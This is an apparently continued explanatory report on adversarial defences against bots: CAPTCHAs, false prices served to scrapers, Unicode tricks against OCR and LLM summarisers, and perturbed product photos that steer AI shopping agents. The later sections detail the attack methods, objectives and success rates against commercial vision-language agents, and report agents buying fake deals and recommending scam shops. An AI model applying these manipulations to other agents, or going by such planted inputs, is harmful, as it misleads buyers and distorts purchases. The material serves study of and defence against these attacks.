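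Many websites now avoid puzzles altogether, which leaves no image to perturb. Ousat and colleagues found one of four common CAPTCHA services on nearly 36,000 popular sites. About two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the visitor's browser and behaviour rather than setting a puzzle. The paid solving services passed it only 23% of the time on average.

### The cost to users

Many people fail even ordinary puzzles. Ding and colleagues gave 23 participants one minute for each puzzle. Only 30% passed an image puzzle at the first attempt, and 22% passed a reasoning puzzle. Adversarial designs had higher pass rates in their own tests, such as 86% for the patches in Capture the Bot. But at that rate people still fail about one attempt in seven, and a shop loses sales to some of those failures.

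The test groups were also unlike the public. Of the 113 people who tried Capture the Bot, 72 were aged 21 to 30 and only four were over 60. Ding and colleagues found that people of different ages and nationalities varied in how well they recognised the illusions. Participants most often failed because they recognised a television character but didn't know its name.

People with poor sight are likely to have the most trouble. A large perturbation can hide detail they need, and puzzles based on faint shapes or precise dragging add further obstacles. A blind person can't solve any of the visual designs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may place a greater burden on disabled users and suggest offering other formats.

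Websites have long offered audio puzzles for blind visitors, but ordinary speech-recognition software has solved those. A bot can request the audio version and avoid the adversarial image.

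## Hiding prices and page content from scrapers

In January 2017, the programs that Walmart used to check Amazon's prices several million times a day stopped working. According to Fortune's *How Amazon’s Bot Army Is Trouncing Walmart in E-Commerce Wars* (2017), Reuters reporters traced the failure to Amazon, which had begun hiding its listings from visitors that used PhantomJS, a web browser made for programmers. Walmart's engineers couldn't get around the block for weeks and had to obtain the prices from another source. Amazon denied running any campaign against rivals' bots, and the block did not target Walmart in particular.

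Retailers scrape because online prices change quickly. Amazon's price for one espresso machine changed four times in 24 hours, moving between $80.06 and $88.16. The wholesaler Boxed tried to respond to rivals' changes in under 20 minutes. People familiar with Amazon told Reuters that bots sometimes made up to 80% of the clicks on its product listings. *What's That Scraping Sound?* (Mayne, 2024) reports a lower figure for a group of online shops, where bots sent 42.1% of 6.9 billion requests in one week. Mayne works for Akamai, which sells bot protection and so benefits if the problem looks large.

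Blocking a bot also alerts its owner. *An industrial perspective on web scraping characteristics and open issues* (Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem at Amadeus, which runs booking systems for airlines. In February 2022, Amadeus's anti-bot software attributed 41% of attempted connections to bots. Scrapers used to take about a day to notice a new block and change their disguise, but by then some did it within a couple of hours.

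### False prices

A site can avoid alerting a bot's owner by letting the bot in and showing it a wrong price. In Public Gaming's *Companies wage invisible data war online, automatically adjusting prices and competitive strategies*, a reprint of a 2018 Wired article, Josh Shaul, then Akamai's vice-president of web security, said that a site might show bots a price of zero or an extremely high one. For some airlines, Akamai instead gave bots stored fares that were slightly out of date, so the airline didn't have to pay a booking company for every look-up. Shaul didn't say how many shops used false prices.

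Butcher (2025), in *Thwarting AI Bots with Edge Content Rewriting*, explains how such a system can work. His company, Fermyon, built one to run with Akamai's bot detector:

1. The detector estimates how likely each visitor is to be a bot. It sends people to the shop's normal site and likely bots to an intermediate server.
2. That server fetches the real page and uses a rule to find the price in the markup. The rule `div.price`, for example, selects any block that the shop's programmers have labelled "price".
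3. It replaces the price with another value and sends the page to the bot.
4. It keeps the altered page for a day or so, which gives repeat visitors a consistent answer and reduces the load on the shop's own server.

The bot's software reads this page correctly, so the method relies on false data rather than an adversarial example. Butcher names no shop that uses the system and doesn't say whether any bots detected the changes. A scraper's owner could easily catch a price of zero, so the method depends on how much a shop can change a price without the owner noticing.

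### Altered fares at an airline

In *Scraping airlines bots*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues (2021) tested this on real scrapers. They worked with an airline whose website received about a million requests a day. Its anti-bot service usually blocked nearly 40% of them. The researchers knew from experience that bots disappeared within minutes if the site gave them a price far from the real one.

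The team built a honeypot, a decoy copy of the booking site. It took the page layout and the true fares from the real system, changed some of the fares and returned a page that otherwise looked the same. The anti-bot service recognised each bot by its signature, a set of browser and request details that let it link visits from different internet addresses. It forwarded requests with a chosen signature to the honeypot.

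The researchers planned to give the bot true fares for three days and then raise the fare by 5% in a random 10% of responses. They would count a trial as a success if the bot kept visiting as usual for at least 14 days after that.

The trial in December 2019 failed before the researchers had altered any fares. They sent 10% of one bot's requests to the honeypot, and after 23 hours its traffic fell sharply. When they raised the share to 50%, the bot disappeared within about half an hour. The logs contained many requests in which one field contradicted the chosen route. The real site answered such requests with a page saying no flights were available, but the honeypot returned fares. The researchers suspect that the bot's operators were sending impossible requests to check whether the site was genuine. They couldn't confirm this, because the bot's traffic had always been irregular.

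For the next trial, in January 2020, they corrected how the honeypot answered impossible requests. They also chose a more regular bot, which sent 300 to 500 requests in the same 40 minutes each day, and redirected all its traffic. The bot received altered fares for 53 days without changing its behaviour. It stopped in early March, just after the airline's home country announced its first major COVID-19 travel restrictions.

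This is good evidence that a scraper can accept small errors for weeks. At about 410 requests a day, the bot would have collected about 2,200 false fares. But the changes raised the average fare in its data by only 0.5%, and the researchers measured only whether the bot kept returning, not whether the errors affected its owner's decisions. A larger change would do more damage but would also be easier to detect. Each trial covered only one bot signature, and all the trials were on the same airline's site.

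False data can also reach real customers. If the anti-bot service mistook a person for this bot, that person would see a page from the honeypot and get an error message when they tried to book. The team saw no such errors during the trials.

### Accent marks that confuse text recognition

A perturbation leaves the true price visible on the page but makes the bot's model misread it. The most direct way to do this is to attack optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into characters.

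*When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this by editing only the text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes accents and other marks that attach to the preceding character. A writer can add them to any letter, even if no language uses that combination. When a computer draws the text, the marks become small changes in the picture.

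The researchers looked for the most damaging marks with an evolutionary search, which needs only the model's output. Each candidate is a list of up to five marks and their positions, stored as numbers. The search starts with 32 random candidates. For each one, it picks three others, *a*, *b* and *c*, and computes

*a* + *F* · (*b* − *c*)

The factor *F* controls the size of the change. The search copies some of the resulting numbers into the candidate and keeps the new version if it misleads the model more. The search ran for ten rounds on 500 texts per test.

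| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR, Microsoft's text-recognition model | Character edits between input and output | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR, then English–French translation | Translation quality score | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR, then a detector of toxic comments | Accuracy | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| German–English translation directly from images | Translation quality score | 57.9 | 24.5 |

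People had little trouble with such text. In a survey with 194 usable responses, at least 93% of people retyped each reported sentence correctly. At least 93% also correctly judged whether each of six sentences was toxic, though the toxic-comment detector had misclassified all six.

However, the marks are visible and look like specks or misplaced accents, so a customer might distrust a price covered in them. Boucher and colleagues tested sentences, not prices, so it is unknown how often a few marks would make a model read £24.99 as another amount. They also point out that deleting the marks before drawing the text defeats the attack completely, and one line of code can do this. A bot that has only a screenshot can't delete them, but most bots that can take a screenshot can also get the text behind it.

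### Hidden characters and model training

Some Unicode characters are invisible. A person sees the same text with or without them, but a language model receives extra tokens, the units in which it processes text.

*ExpShield* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses such characters to stop language models from memorising a web page and repeating it word for word. Web designers can get the same effect with page styling that hides extra text. The method doesn't stop anyone from scraping the page or training on it.

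To measure memorisation, the researchers compare how predictable a model finds a text with how predictable it finds other texts of the same kind:

exposure(*x*) = −ln(share of texts that the model finds at least as predictable as *x*)

Common phrases are predictable even for a model that was not trained on the page. The researchers therefore subtract the exposure in a model trained without *x* from the exposure in a model trained on it, and call the difference "instance exploitation". If a text is among the most predictable 1% for a model trained on it, but only the most predictable 20% for a model trained without it, its exposures are 4.6 and 1.6, so its instance exploitation is 3. Perfect protection would reduce instance exploitation to zero.

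Liu and colleagues found that how much a language model memorises a text depends mainly on the text's unusual tokens. ExpShield places hidden characters at those points and adds artificial unusual tokens as decoys. It keeps every original character, so the page still reads normally.

The researchers then tested whether an attacker could tell which texts a model had trained on. They measured how often the attacker gave a higher score to a training text than to an unseen one, where 0.5 is guessing. ExpShield lowered this from 0.95 to 0.55, even when someone had tampered with the model to make it leak more. The largest model tested had 7 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models have.

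The design assumes a company that ignores a site's rules on crawling but doesn't try to remove the protection. Liu and colleagues argue that removing it would take effort and increase the company's legal risk. They also report that the protection is somewhat robust to removal. But routine text cleaning often deletes invisible characters, so a company could remove some of the protection without intending to.

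ExpShield also doesn't hide prices. A scraper still receives the exact figure, and a repricer can use it without memorising the page around it.

### Spoiling an agent's summary

An AI agent that browses the web often collects more text than its model can handle at once, so it summarises the text before using it. Wang (2026), in *Out of Sight*, uses hidden characters to spoil that summary. The method, called CAPE, has three stages:

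1. **Search on an open model.** The page owner uses a surrogate to find hidden sequences that disrupt its predictions of the next token.
2. **Adapt to the target.** An evolutionary search combines and changes the best sequences, then tests them on the commercial model that the agent is likely to use.
3. **Save queries.** A small ranking model learns from the results and picks the most promising candidates, so each text needs at most 100 queries to the commercial model.

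In the search on the open model, each sequence receives this score:

average over positions of [*H* + 0.75 · log *q*(odd tokens) − 0.30 · log *q*(ordinary tokens)]

*H* is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens. The probabilities *q* cover both tokens that rarely belong in fluent text and tokens that often do. A high score therefore means that the model's predictions are uncertain and its output is likely to be nonsense. In the main tests, the hidden characters made the text about 5% longer.

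The table shows how much key information the summaries lost, on a scale where higher numbers mean greater loss.

| Content | GPT-4.1: CAPE / best earlier method | Gemini 3 Flash: CAPE / best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Long documents | 56.4 / 41.8 | 51.9 / 36.2 |
| Computer code | 40.6 / 24.1 | 34.1 / 25.9 |
| Dialogues | 53.5 / 34.0 | 44.1 / 33.1 |

Wang's headline result is a gain of up to 75.8% over the strongest earlier method. This is a relative gain in score, not the share of information lost. It seems to come from the test on code with GPT-4.1, where CAPE scored 40.6 and HardCom scored 23.1. Another earlier method, TAP, scored 24.1 on the same test, so the gain over TAP is 68%. In the other five comparisons, the gain ranges from 32% to 57%.

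CAPE's advantage in appearance is larger. On Wang's measure of visible change, its texts scored 1.4 to 3.4, while HardCom's and TAP's scored 26 to 52. Random hidden characters caused almost no loss of information, so the choice of sequence matters.

Much of the effect depends on knowing which model will read the page. When Wang used the sequences from the open model without adapting them, the loss on long documents with GPT-4.1 was 30.7, lower than the best earlier method's. A page owner who doesn't know the agent's model could combine sequences made for several popular systems. Wang reports that this worked on all four systems tested.

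Two of those systems were closer to everyday use. In an agent built with LangGraph, a widely used programming framework, CAPE scored 59.7 for lost accuracy on later tasks, compared with 2.1 for random hidden characters. CAPE also caused GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to produce many more malformed answers.

All of these tests assume that the crawler passes the text to the model without cleaning it. Wang acknowledges that a determined crawler could delete the hidden characters, and leaves tests against such crawlers to future work. He argues that deleting them by default could damage code and other text in which formatting matters. Some languages and emoji need certain invisible characters, but a crawler could delete them from a price without damaging it. The tests also didn't include shop pages, and a bot looking for a price might extract it before summarising anything.

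### Image cloaks

Artists and people who post photographs online use similar methods, often called cloaks. Fawkes and LowKey alter portraits so that face-recognition systems fail to identify the person. Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago, protect art from image generators. Glaze alters a picture so that a generator trained on it learns a different style from the artist's. Nightshade tries to damage the generator by teaching it false associations, such as linking the word "dog" to images of something else.

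Other researchers have found ways to remove these cloaks. In 2024, Robert Hönig and colleagues showed that simple processing, such as adding noise and then enlarging the picture with an AI tool, greatly weakened Glaze and similar protections. A year later, LightShed used a network trained to recognise and remove Nightshade's perturbations.

### The protector moves first

The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* describes all protection of this kind with two conditions. The owner changes a picture *x* into *x̃* before publishing it, so that

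*d*(*x*, *x̃*) ≤ *ε* and *F*(*g*(*x̃*)) ≠ *y*

The first condition limits the change, *d*, so that people can still use the picture. In the second, *F* is the unwanted program, *y* is the result its operator wants, and *g* is anything the operator does to the picture before running *F*, such as compressing it or removing noise. The owner chooses the protected picture, *x̃*, once, and the operator can then try as many combinations of *F* and *g* on it as needed.

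Zhang and colleagues compare protective methods by asking three questions:

- **Does the protection transfer?** For a protector, the hardest and most realistic case is a black-box model.
- **Does it survive changes?** A protection may work on an untouched file, survive routine compression or resist someone who is trying to remove it.
- **How realistic is the evidence?** It may come from a laboratory, from outside systems or users, or from sustained use.

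The survey finds that claims of protection most often fail when someone tries to remove the protection, and that most studies don't test this thoroughly. It covers only images, but the same questions apply to text. Wang tested CAPE realistically, on a commercial product, but it has not been tested against a crawler that cleans its input.

Prices are easier to protect than art in one respect, because they go out of date quickly. A picture copied today will still be useful when a better way to remove the perturbation appears years later, but a price may be useless by tomorrow. The shop can also publish a new perturbation with each new price. However, Amadeus's experience suggests that scrapers can respond within hours, and the shop can't see how the bot's model read the page, so it could keep publishing a perturbation that no longer works.

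### What a price bot reads

Perturbed images have no effect on a bot that reads prices from the markup. In *Web Price Extraction*, Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo (2026) call such scrapers "browserless" because they never draw the page, which makes them faster and cheaper than bots that run a full browser.

Their own system splits the markup into fragments and uses rules about format, meaning and frequency to identify which fragment contains the price. The system adjusts the weight it gives each rule according to past results, and an evolutionary search tunes its other settings. These changes raised the share of extracted prices that were correct from 77.2% to 87.3%.

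So about one in eight extracted prices was wrong even without an attack. Anyone who relies on such a scraper already needs to check for implausible prices, and those checks would also catch some deliberate errors.

Invisible characters are part of a page's text, so they can reach a scraper that doesn't use a browser. One placed inside "24.99" might stop a simple rule from recognising the number. The scraper's owner could fix that by deleting all invisible characters first.

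If a shop publishes a price only as a perturbed picture, blind customers can't read it, because their screen readers need text. If the shop adds a text description for them, a scraper can read that instead. Many shops also put prices in the markup in a standard format so that search engines can display them, and a scraper can use the same data.

Hidden characters and stray accents can also make a screen reader mispronounce or break up a word, and they may prevent a search from matching a product's name. Wang notes that methods like CAPE could obstruct accessibility services and researchers' crawlers. Retailers usually want to appear in search results and on price-comparison sites, both of which rely on bots.

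A shop could limit this harm by sending the perturbed page only to unwanted bots it has identified, but it could also block those bots or send them a false price, which works on any scraper that trusts the page. Perturbation adds protection only against bots the shop hasn't detected. To reach them, the shop has to send the perturbed page to everyone it hasn't identified, including its customers.

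### What companies sell

Large shops have strong defenses against scrapers. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that general retail sites average 2.60 out of 5 for scraping difficulty, compared with 1.58 across all industries. The figures come from Zyte, which sells scraping services. Most of the methods that companies document involve detecting a bot and then deciding what to send it.

| Method | What the bot receives | Example |
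|---|---|---|
| Blocking | An error or no listings | Amazon's block on PhantomJS |
| Puzzles and browser tests | A CAPTCHA or code that checks the browser | Amadeus |
| Wasting the bot's time | A slow reply or a long calculation | Techniques that anti-bot companies offer |
| Charging | A request for payment | Akamai's partnership with TollBit |
| Stored or false data | An old or altered price | Stored fares for airlines; Fermyon's rewriting server |
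| Perturbation | A true page that misleads a model | No documented product for price bots |

Akamai's Bot Manager, a typical example, scores each visitor from 0 (human) to 100 (bot). According to Akamai, the customer then decides which scores to watch, challenge or act against. The customer can also use the "serve alternate" action to send bots different content. A separate Akamai product, Content Protector, checks for signs of headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are common in scraping.

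Documented commercial defenses against price scrapers therefore make almost no use of adversarial perturbation. The public product documentation found so far describes no imperceptible perturbations for this purpose. The closest commercial example is the CAPTCHA images from Arkose Labs, which protect access to a site but don't disguise the prices on it. Shops could be using perturbations privately, but there is no public evidence of it.

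## Altered product images and AI shopping agents

A shop that blocks price scrapers may still welcome AI shopping agents, because they bring customers. These programs use a language model or a vision-language model to compare products for a user, and sometimes pay for them. Many agents work from screenshots, so the model receives the product photographs along with the titles and prices. On a marketplace such as Amazon, sellers supply those photographs. A seller could add a perturbation that people don't notice but that makes the agent more likely to choose the product.

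Zhang and colleagues, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, treat this as one kind of "AI authority laundering", in which an attacker gets a trusted model to say something that people might not believe if the attacker said it. Their threat model has three parties: an adversary who supplies a picture, a model that answers a question about it, and an observer who also sees the picture. The attack succeeds if the answer helps the adversary and the observer sees nothing wrong. For a product listing, the observer is anyone who might check the picture later, such as the marketplace's fraud team.

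Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help against this attack, because the model breaks no rules when it misreads an altered product image.

To plan an attack, the researchers first imagine an adversary who can show people one picture and the model a completely different one. If even this adversary would fail, no perturbation can succeed. For example, if a user asks who died today, no picture will make a model that checks the news give a false answer. But a model will usually prefer a Rolex to a cheaper watch, so a cheap watch that it mistakes for a Rolex should win the comparison.

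They then approximated this with the CLIP method described earlier, which moves the photograph's embedding towards that of a target picture. They ran 15,000 steps of PGD with random transformations and a typical budget of 8/255. They attacked six commercial models without using their weights: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

### The watch experiments

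In the main shopping test, six models compared photographs of a $50 entry-level watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, and all six recommended the G-Shock. The researchers then altered the photograph of the cheaper watch to make its embedding match that of a $10,000 Rolex Submariner, and all six models recommended the cheaper watch.

They also tried ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. They took a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with a picture of a candy watch, altered to match an Apple Watch. They asked Atlas to choose among the first three watches, and it picked the candy one, calling it "more premium" than the others. This was a single trial on a screenshot, with no live listing and no purchase, and a random choice would have picked the candy watch a third of the time.

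In a third experiment, the researchers sabotaged the better product. All six models preferred a $400 Apple Watch to a $280 Samsung Galaxy Watch. When the researchers altered the Apple Watch photograph to match a toy candy watch, most of the models switched to the Samsung, although the budget was only 4/255. At that budget, attempts to make models mistake one celebrity for another almost always failed. Sabotage is probably easier because the model only has to rate the Apple Watch lower, without having to identify it as a candy watch.

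Zhang and colleagues measured success rates on larger sets of images, but not for shopping:

| Goal of the attack | Altered images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model name a chosen wrong celebrity | 90 | 22% to 54% across four models |
| Stop the model from naming the right celebrity | The same 90 | 84% to 96% across four models |
| Make the model call a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8, with five tries each | 38% to 100% across six models |
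| Get an image generator to redraw an explicit photograph as a cartoon | 100 | 70% to 100%, depending on the generator and the target picture |

The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% comes from the celebrity and explicit-image tests. The shopping cases are demonstrations with a few products the researchers chose by hand, so they don't show how often an ordinary seller would succeed. However, a seller could try several altered photos on a public chatbot before uploading the best one.

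### Text, wordy answers and visible noise

The attack works less well on images that contain readable text. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, every model still identified the right person from the words. Altering the whole screenshot fooled the models, unless the question directed them to the text. For medicine boxes, which carry large print, the attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, and even then the models often repeated the printed name.

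A shopping listing also includes a title, a price and reviews, which the perturbation doesn't change. The comparison with the G-Shock used photographs of the watches, so it may overstate the effect on a full listing.

A long answer can also expose the attack. In another test, the researchers altered a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes to match Nike Air Jordans, using a budget of 16/255. Grok recommended the worn-out shoes over a new pair but praised their "Air Jordan styling", which an attentive buyer would find odd. An attacker who writes the question can avoid this by asking for a one-word answer, but a seller can't control what the buyer asks. If an agent makes the purchase without explaining its choice, the buyer doesn't get this clue.

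The noise can also be visible, showing up as faint shapes in a large picture even at 4/255 or 8/255. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT all identified a portrait and its altered copy as different people, but when the researchers asked which image had been manipulated, all three chose correctly. A marketplace could use a model to check new photographs for such noise, though it would have no original for comparison and would need to avoid rejecting honest sellers.

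Letting an agent search the web for the picture may not help. Google's reverse image search returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

Published tests on newer commercial models seem to measure how the models describe images rather than what they buy. Jia and colleagues' attack misled Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on more than half of image pairs, using twice the usual budget of the watch experiments. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports attacks on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through their ordinary web pages. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The watch attack would probably still work on some newer models, but a purchase depends on more than recognising the picture.

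### Agents in mock shops

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) tested whole purchases instead of single questions, using a mock web shop and two small open-weight models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An agent received a command such as "buy a sweater", sent screenshots to the model and carried out the clicks it returned. The photograph of one wrong product had been altered within a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often the agent bought the right product in 630 trials per condition.

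| Attack | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Repeated gradient sign | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| CLIP-based | 33.1% | 84.5% |

The study reports attack success rates of up to 66.9% for LLaVA and 15.5% for Qwen. These rates are 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they include mistakes the agents make without any attack. The strongest attack added about 57 percentage points of error for LLaVA and 14 for Qwen.

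The strongest attack moved the photograph's embedding away from the original in four versions of CLIP, without using the agents' weights. The other two were white-box attacks, which used the agent's own gradients. The result for LLaVA is easy to explain, because its image encoder is one of those four versions of CLIP. For Qwen, the result suggests that the white-box attacks were weak, since an attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them. Qwen's high scores are therefore limited evidence of robustness.

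A better attack did succeed on a newer Qwen model with half the budget. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, assume a seller who controls one photograph but not its position on the page or the products around it. The agent answers with the coordinates of a click, which change with the position, so the seller has no fixed answer to aim for. They targeted the model's attention instead, the internal weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next piece of output:

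maximise the average over positions and rival products of log(*a*/*b*), such that ‖*η*‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Here *a* is the attention on the seller's photograph and *b* is the attention on the whole screenshot. A model that attends almost entirely to one product while choosing will probably choose that product.

In a mock shop with five products, agents chose the target product about 20% of the time before the attack and 83.7% of the time after it, averaged over the models tested. With Qwen3-VL, the rate after the attack was 93.3% in the main setting. An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the perturbation, but the perturbation also worked on fine-tuned versions of the same model. Companies build agents on open models such as Qwen3-VL, so a seller might not need access to the exact agent.

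A seller without access to the model's weights would have done better by writing text on the product photograph than by using an older black-box perturbation. On Qwen3-VL, the target's share was 19.5% with an unaltered photograph, 17.4% with the perturbation, and 43.2% with the added text.

Ordinary image compression also weakens these attacks. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, point out that JPEG compression cut Seip and Hein's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, close to chance. Including compression in the optimisation raised it only to 53.3%.

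In their own tests, Lin and colleagues allowed visible changes of up to 64/255, which still left the products recognisable to people. Perturbations designed to survive web processing redirected a Qwen3-VL agent on 37 of 60 pages. They still worked on 31 pages after a simulated website halved each photograph's size, compressed it and enlarged it again.

Cleaning the screenshot with a diffusion model before the agent used it was a good defence against these perturbations. The agent then chose correctly on 85% of attacked pages, and its accuracy on ordinary pages fell by three percentage points. With very strong JPEG compression instead, it chose correctly on 68% of attacked pages, and its accuracy on ordinary pages fell by 7.5 points. The 85% and 68% figures are for attackers who knew the agent's model but not its defence.

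### Fake deals and fake shops

A seller can also mislead an agent without altering product images. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test of nine AI models over 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought a plainly fake deal in 37% of the runs, and Claude Opus was the only model that never did. If each model did the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

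Scammers can also fake whole shops, and CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that they use AI to create them. The company Podqi asked three chatbots questions about 151 brands, such as which websites sell them and whether they ship abroad. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of these shops impersonated real retailers, while others used the names of defunct ones or sold knock-offs. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the user against it.

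Agents also make many mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test by the payment company Visa in which agents failed nearly half of their shopping tasks. Because ordinary errors are so common, a buyer who receives the wrong television has little reason to suspect an altered image. But buyers who know how often agents fail may check their choices, which makes any deception less effective.

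### When altering the photograph pays

The 37% for the fake deal is hard to compare with the success rates of perturbations because the models and tasks differ. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared wording and perturbation on the same task in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*. An agent chose one of eight suitable products, and the seller could change the description and photograph of one of them. A language model repeatedly rewrote the description, keeping its meaning and checking each time which product the agent chose. The perturbation, with a budget of 8/255, moved the photograph towards phrases such as "Best" plus the product category.

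The table shows results for an agent based on GPT-4.1. In a separate detection test, GPT-4.1 was told that one of eight items had been manipulated and was asked to find it.

| Change to the listing | Agent chose the product | Detector found the item |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Rewritten description | 67% | 18.5% |
| Rewritten description and altered photograph | 71% | 26% |
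| Description that openly calls the product the best | 70% | 98% |

With 100 trials per condition, the difference between 67% and 71% could easily be chance. The altered photograph also made the manipulation slightly easier to detect. A seller who can freely edit the description therefore gains almost nothing on this model by also altering the photograph, and the rewritten description doesn't have to be false.

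Altering the photograph had a larger effect when the seller did not change the text. In a related test, an altered photograph raised the product's share from 11.8% to 18.8% with GPT-4.1 and from 6.5% to 25.3% with Qwen-2.5-VL. This could help a seller whose marketplace requires standard descriptions or whose rivals have already optimised theirs.

An altered photograph can also be more effective than a visible label. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) asked agents to buy the cheaper product in each of 200 pairs. They altered the photograph of the more expensive product to move its embedding towards those of 500 cheap products. The table shows how often each model chose the more expensive product when the attackers didn't have that model's weights.

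| Photograph of the dearer product | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| With a "Best Deal" label | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| With a perturbation of up to 8/255 | 41% | 39% | 35% |

These agents could read the prices but didn't always use them. In one successful attack on an item priced at $499, the agent's reasoning included "it looks like the basic option". However, the attack assumed that the seller knew the page's layout, and the commercial models are now more than two years old. An agent that extracted the prices as text and used ordinary code to compare them would avoid this mistake. Qian and Kang reduced the attack success rate to below 10% by combining a robust image encoder with a check before each action, although this lowered accuracy on unaltered pages.

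The main advantage of a perturbation over a fake deal is that people see nothing false. If a seller uses a picture of a Rolex to sell a $50 watch, the marketplace can remove the listing and the buyer can demand a refund. If the seller instead alters a photograph of the $50 watch, buyers still see the watch they will receive, so it is much harder to prove that the seller cheated. This matters only to a seller who expects to stay on the marketplace. A scammer who plans to disappear after a few sales can use a fake deal, which takes no computation and doesn't depend on the model's image encoder.

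Sabotaging a rival is harder, because a seller normally can't change the photograph on the rival's listing. The seller could publish an altered picture of the rival's product elsewhere, such as in a comparison chart, but the agent would have to find that chart and rely on it.

All of these perturbation experiments used mock shops, screenshots or pictures that the researchers supplied. None documents a seller using an altered photograph on a real marketplace.

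## Misleading the algorithms that set prices

If a rival's repricing software copies competitors' prices, a seller can influence it by changing a price of its own, without altering a photograph or hiding anything on a page. This is strategic pricing, because customers can buy at the new price and the software reads it correctly. It isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense, and neither is a false price shown only to a scraper.

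Attacks on trading systems are closer to attacks on image networks, because some trading programs use neural networks. A small, calculated change to the market data can reverse such a network's forecast.

### Leading a 1% rule to a chosen price

Suppose that sellers A and B stock the same kettle, which costs each of them £20. Every hour, B's repricer applies one rule:

B's next price = 0.99 × A's current price, but never below £21 or above £40

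A can discover B's pricing rule by trying a few prices. If A charges £25 and then £26, B responds with £24.75 and £25.74, which is 99% of A's price each time. A can then get B to charge any price between £21 and £40 by charging that price divided by 0.99. For example, A charges £30 to get B to charge £29.70.

Whether A gains from this depends on the buyers. Suppose 100 people buy a kettle each day. Sixty choose the cheaper seller, and the other 40 buy from A as long as it charges no more than £1 extra. When A charges £22 and B £21.78, A makes a profit of £80 a day and B makes £106.80. If the same number of people still buy at £30 and £29.70, A makes £400 and B £582. A couldn't have raised its price to £30 against a rival that stayed at £21.78, because all 40 of its customers would have left.

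If every buyer chooses the lowest price, A sells nothing while it stays at £30. But A knows B's next price an hour in advance. After an hour at £30, A drops to £29.69 just as B moves to £29.70, and A gets every sale. An hour later, B moves to £29.39 and A to £29.38. After ten hours of this, A's price is £27.04, and A returns to £30 for an hour to restart the cycle. A then makes all the sales in ten of every eleven hours, at an average price of £28.35.

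The same rule can also produce low prices. If A used it too, both prices would fall from about £30 to the £21 minimum within 36 hours.

*Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) describes two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing rules accidentally drove prices up in 2011. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and a book about flies eventually cost more than $23 million. Schwartz estimates that neither seller noticed for nearly two months. A price ceiling would have stopped the rise, but the prices might then have stayed at the ceiling.

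Amazon and Walmart both offer sellers free repricers with rules like B's. The seller chooses which competitor's price to follow and how far above or below it to stay, and can set a minimum and a maximum price.

### Mapping a learned pricing policy

Some repricers learn a policy from past profits instead of following a written rule. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, showed in simulations how a seller could exploit one. In their main market, two firms sell the same product and choose prices from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.04. Firm *i*'s profit in each round is

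*r*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) · (*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the number of units it sells, *p*ᵢ is its price and *c*ᵢ is its cost per unit, which the researchers set to zero. Both firms see the two current prices, and each sets its next price based on them, using its policy, *π*ᵢ.

The rival used one of three published Q-learning algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table with a value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for choosing price *a* when the current pair of prices is *s*. After each round, it updates the entry it used:

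*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* · [*r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here, *r* is the profit just earned, and the last term is the best value available from the new pair of prices, *s*′. The learning rate, *α*, sets how quickly the table changes, and *γ* sets how much future profits count. The algorithm trained against a copy of itself until its policy settled. After that, it always responded to the same pair of prices in the same way.

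The attacker began with no knowledge of this policy and learned it by trading:

1. It set a price, watched the rival's response and recorded it.
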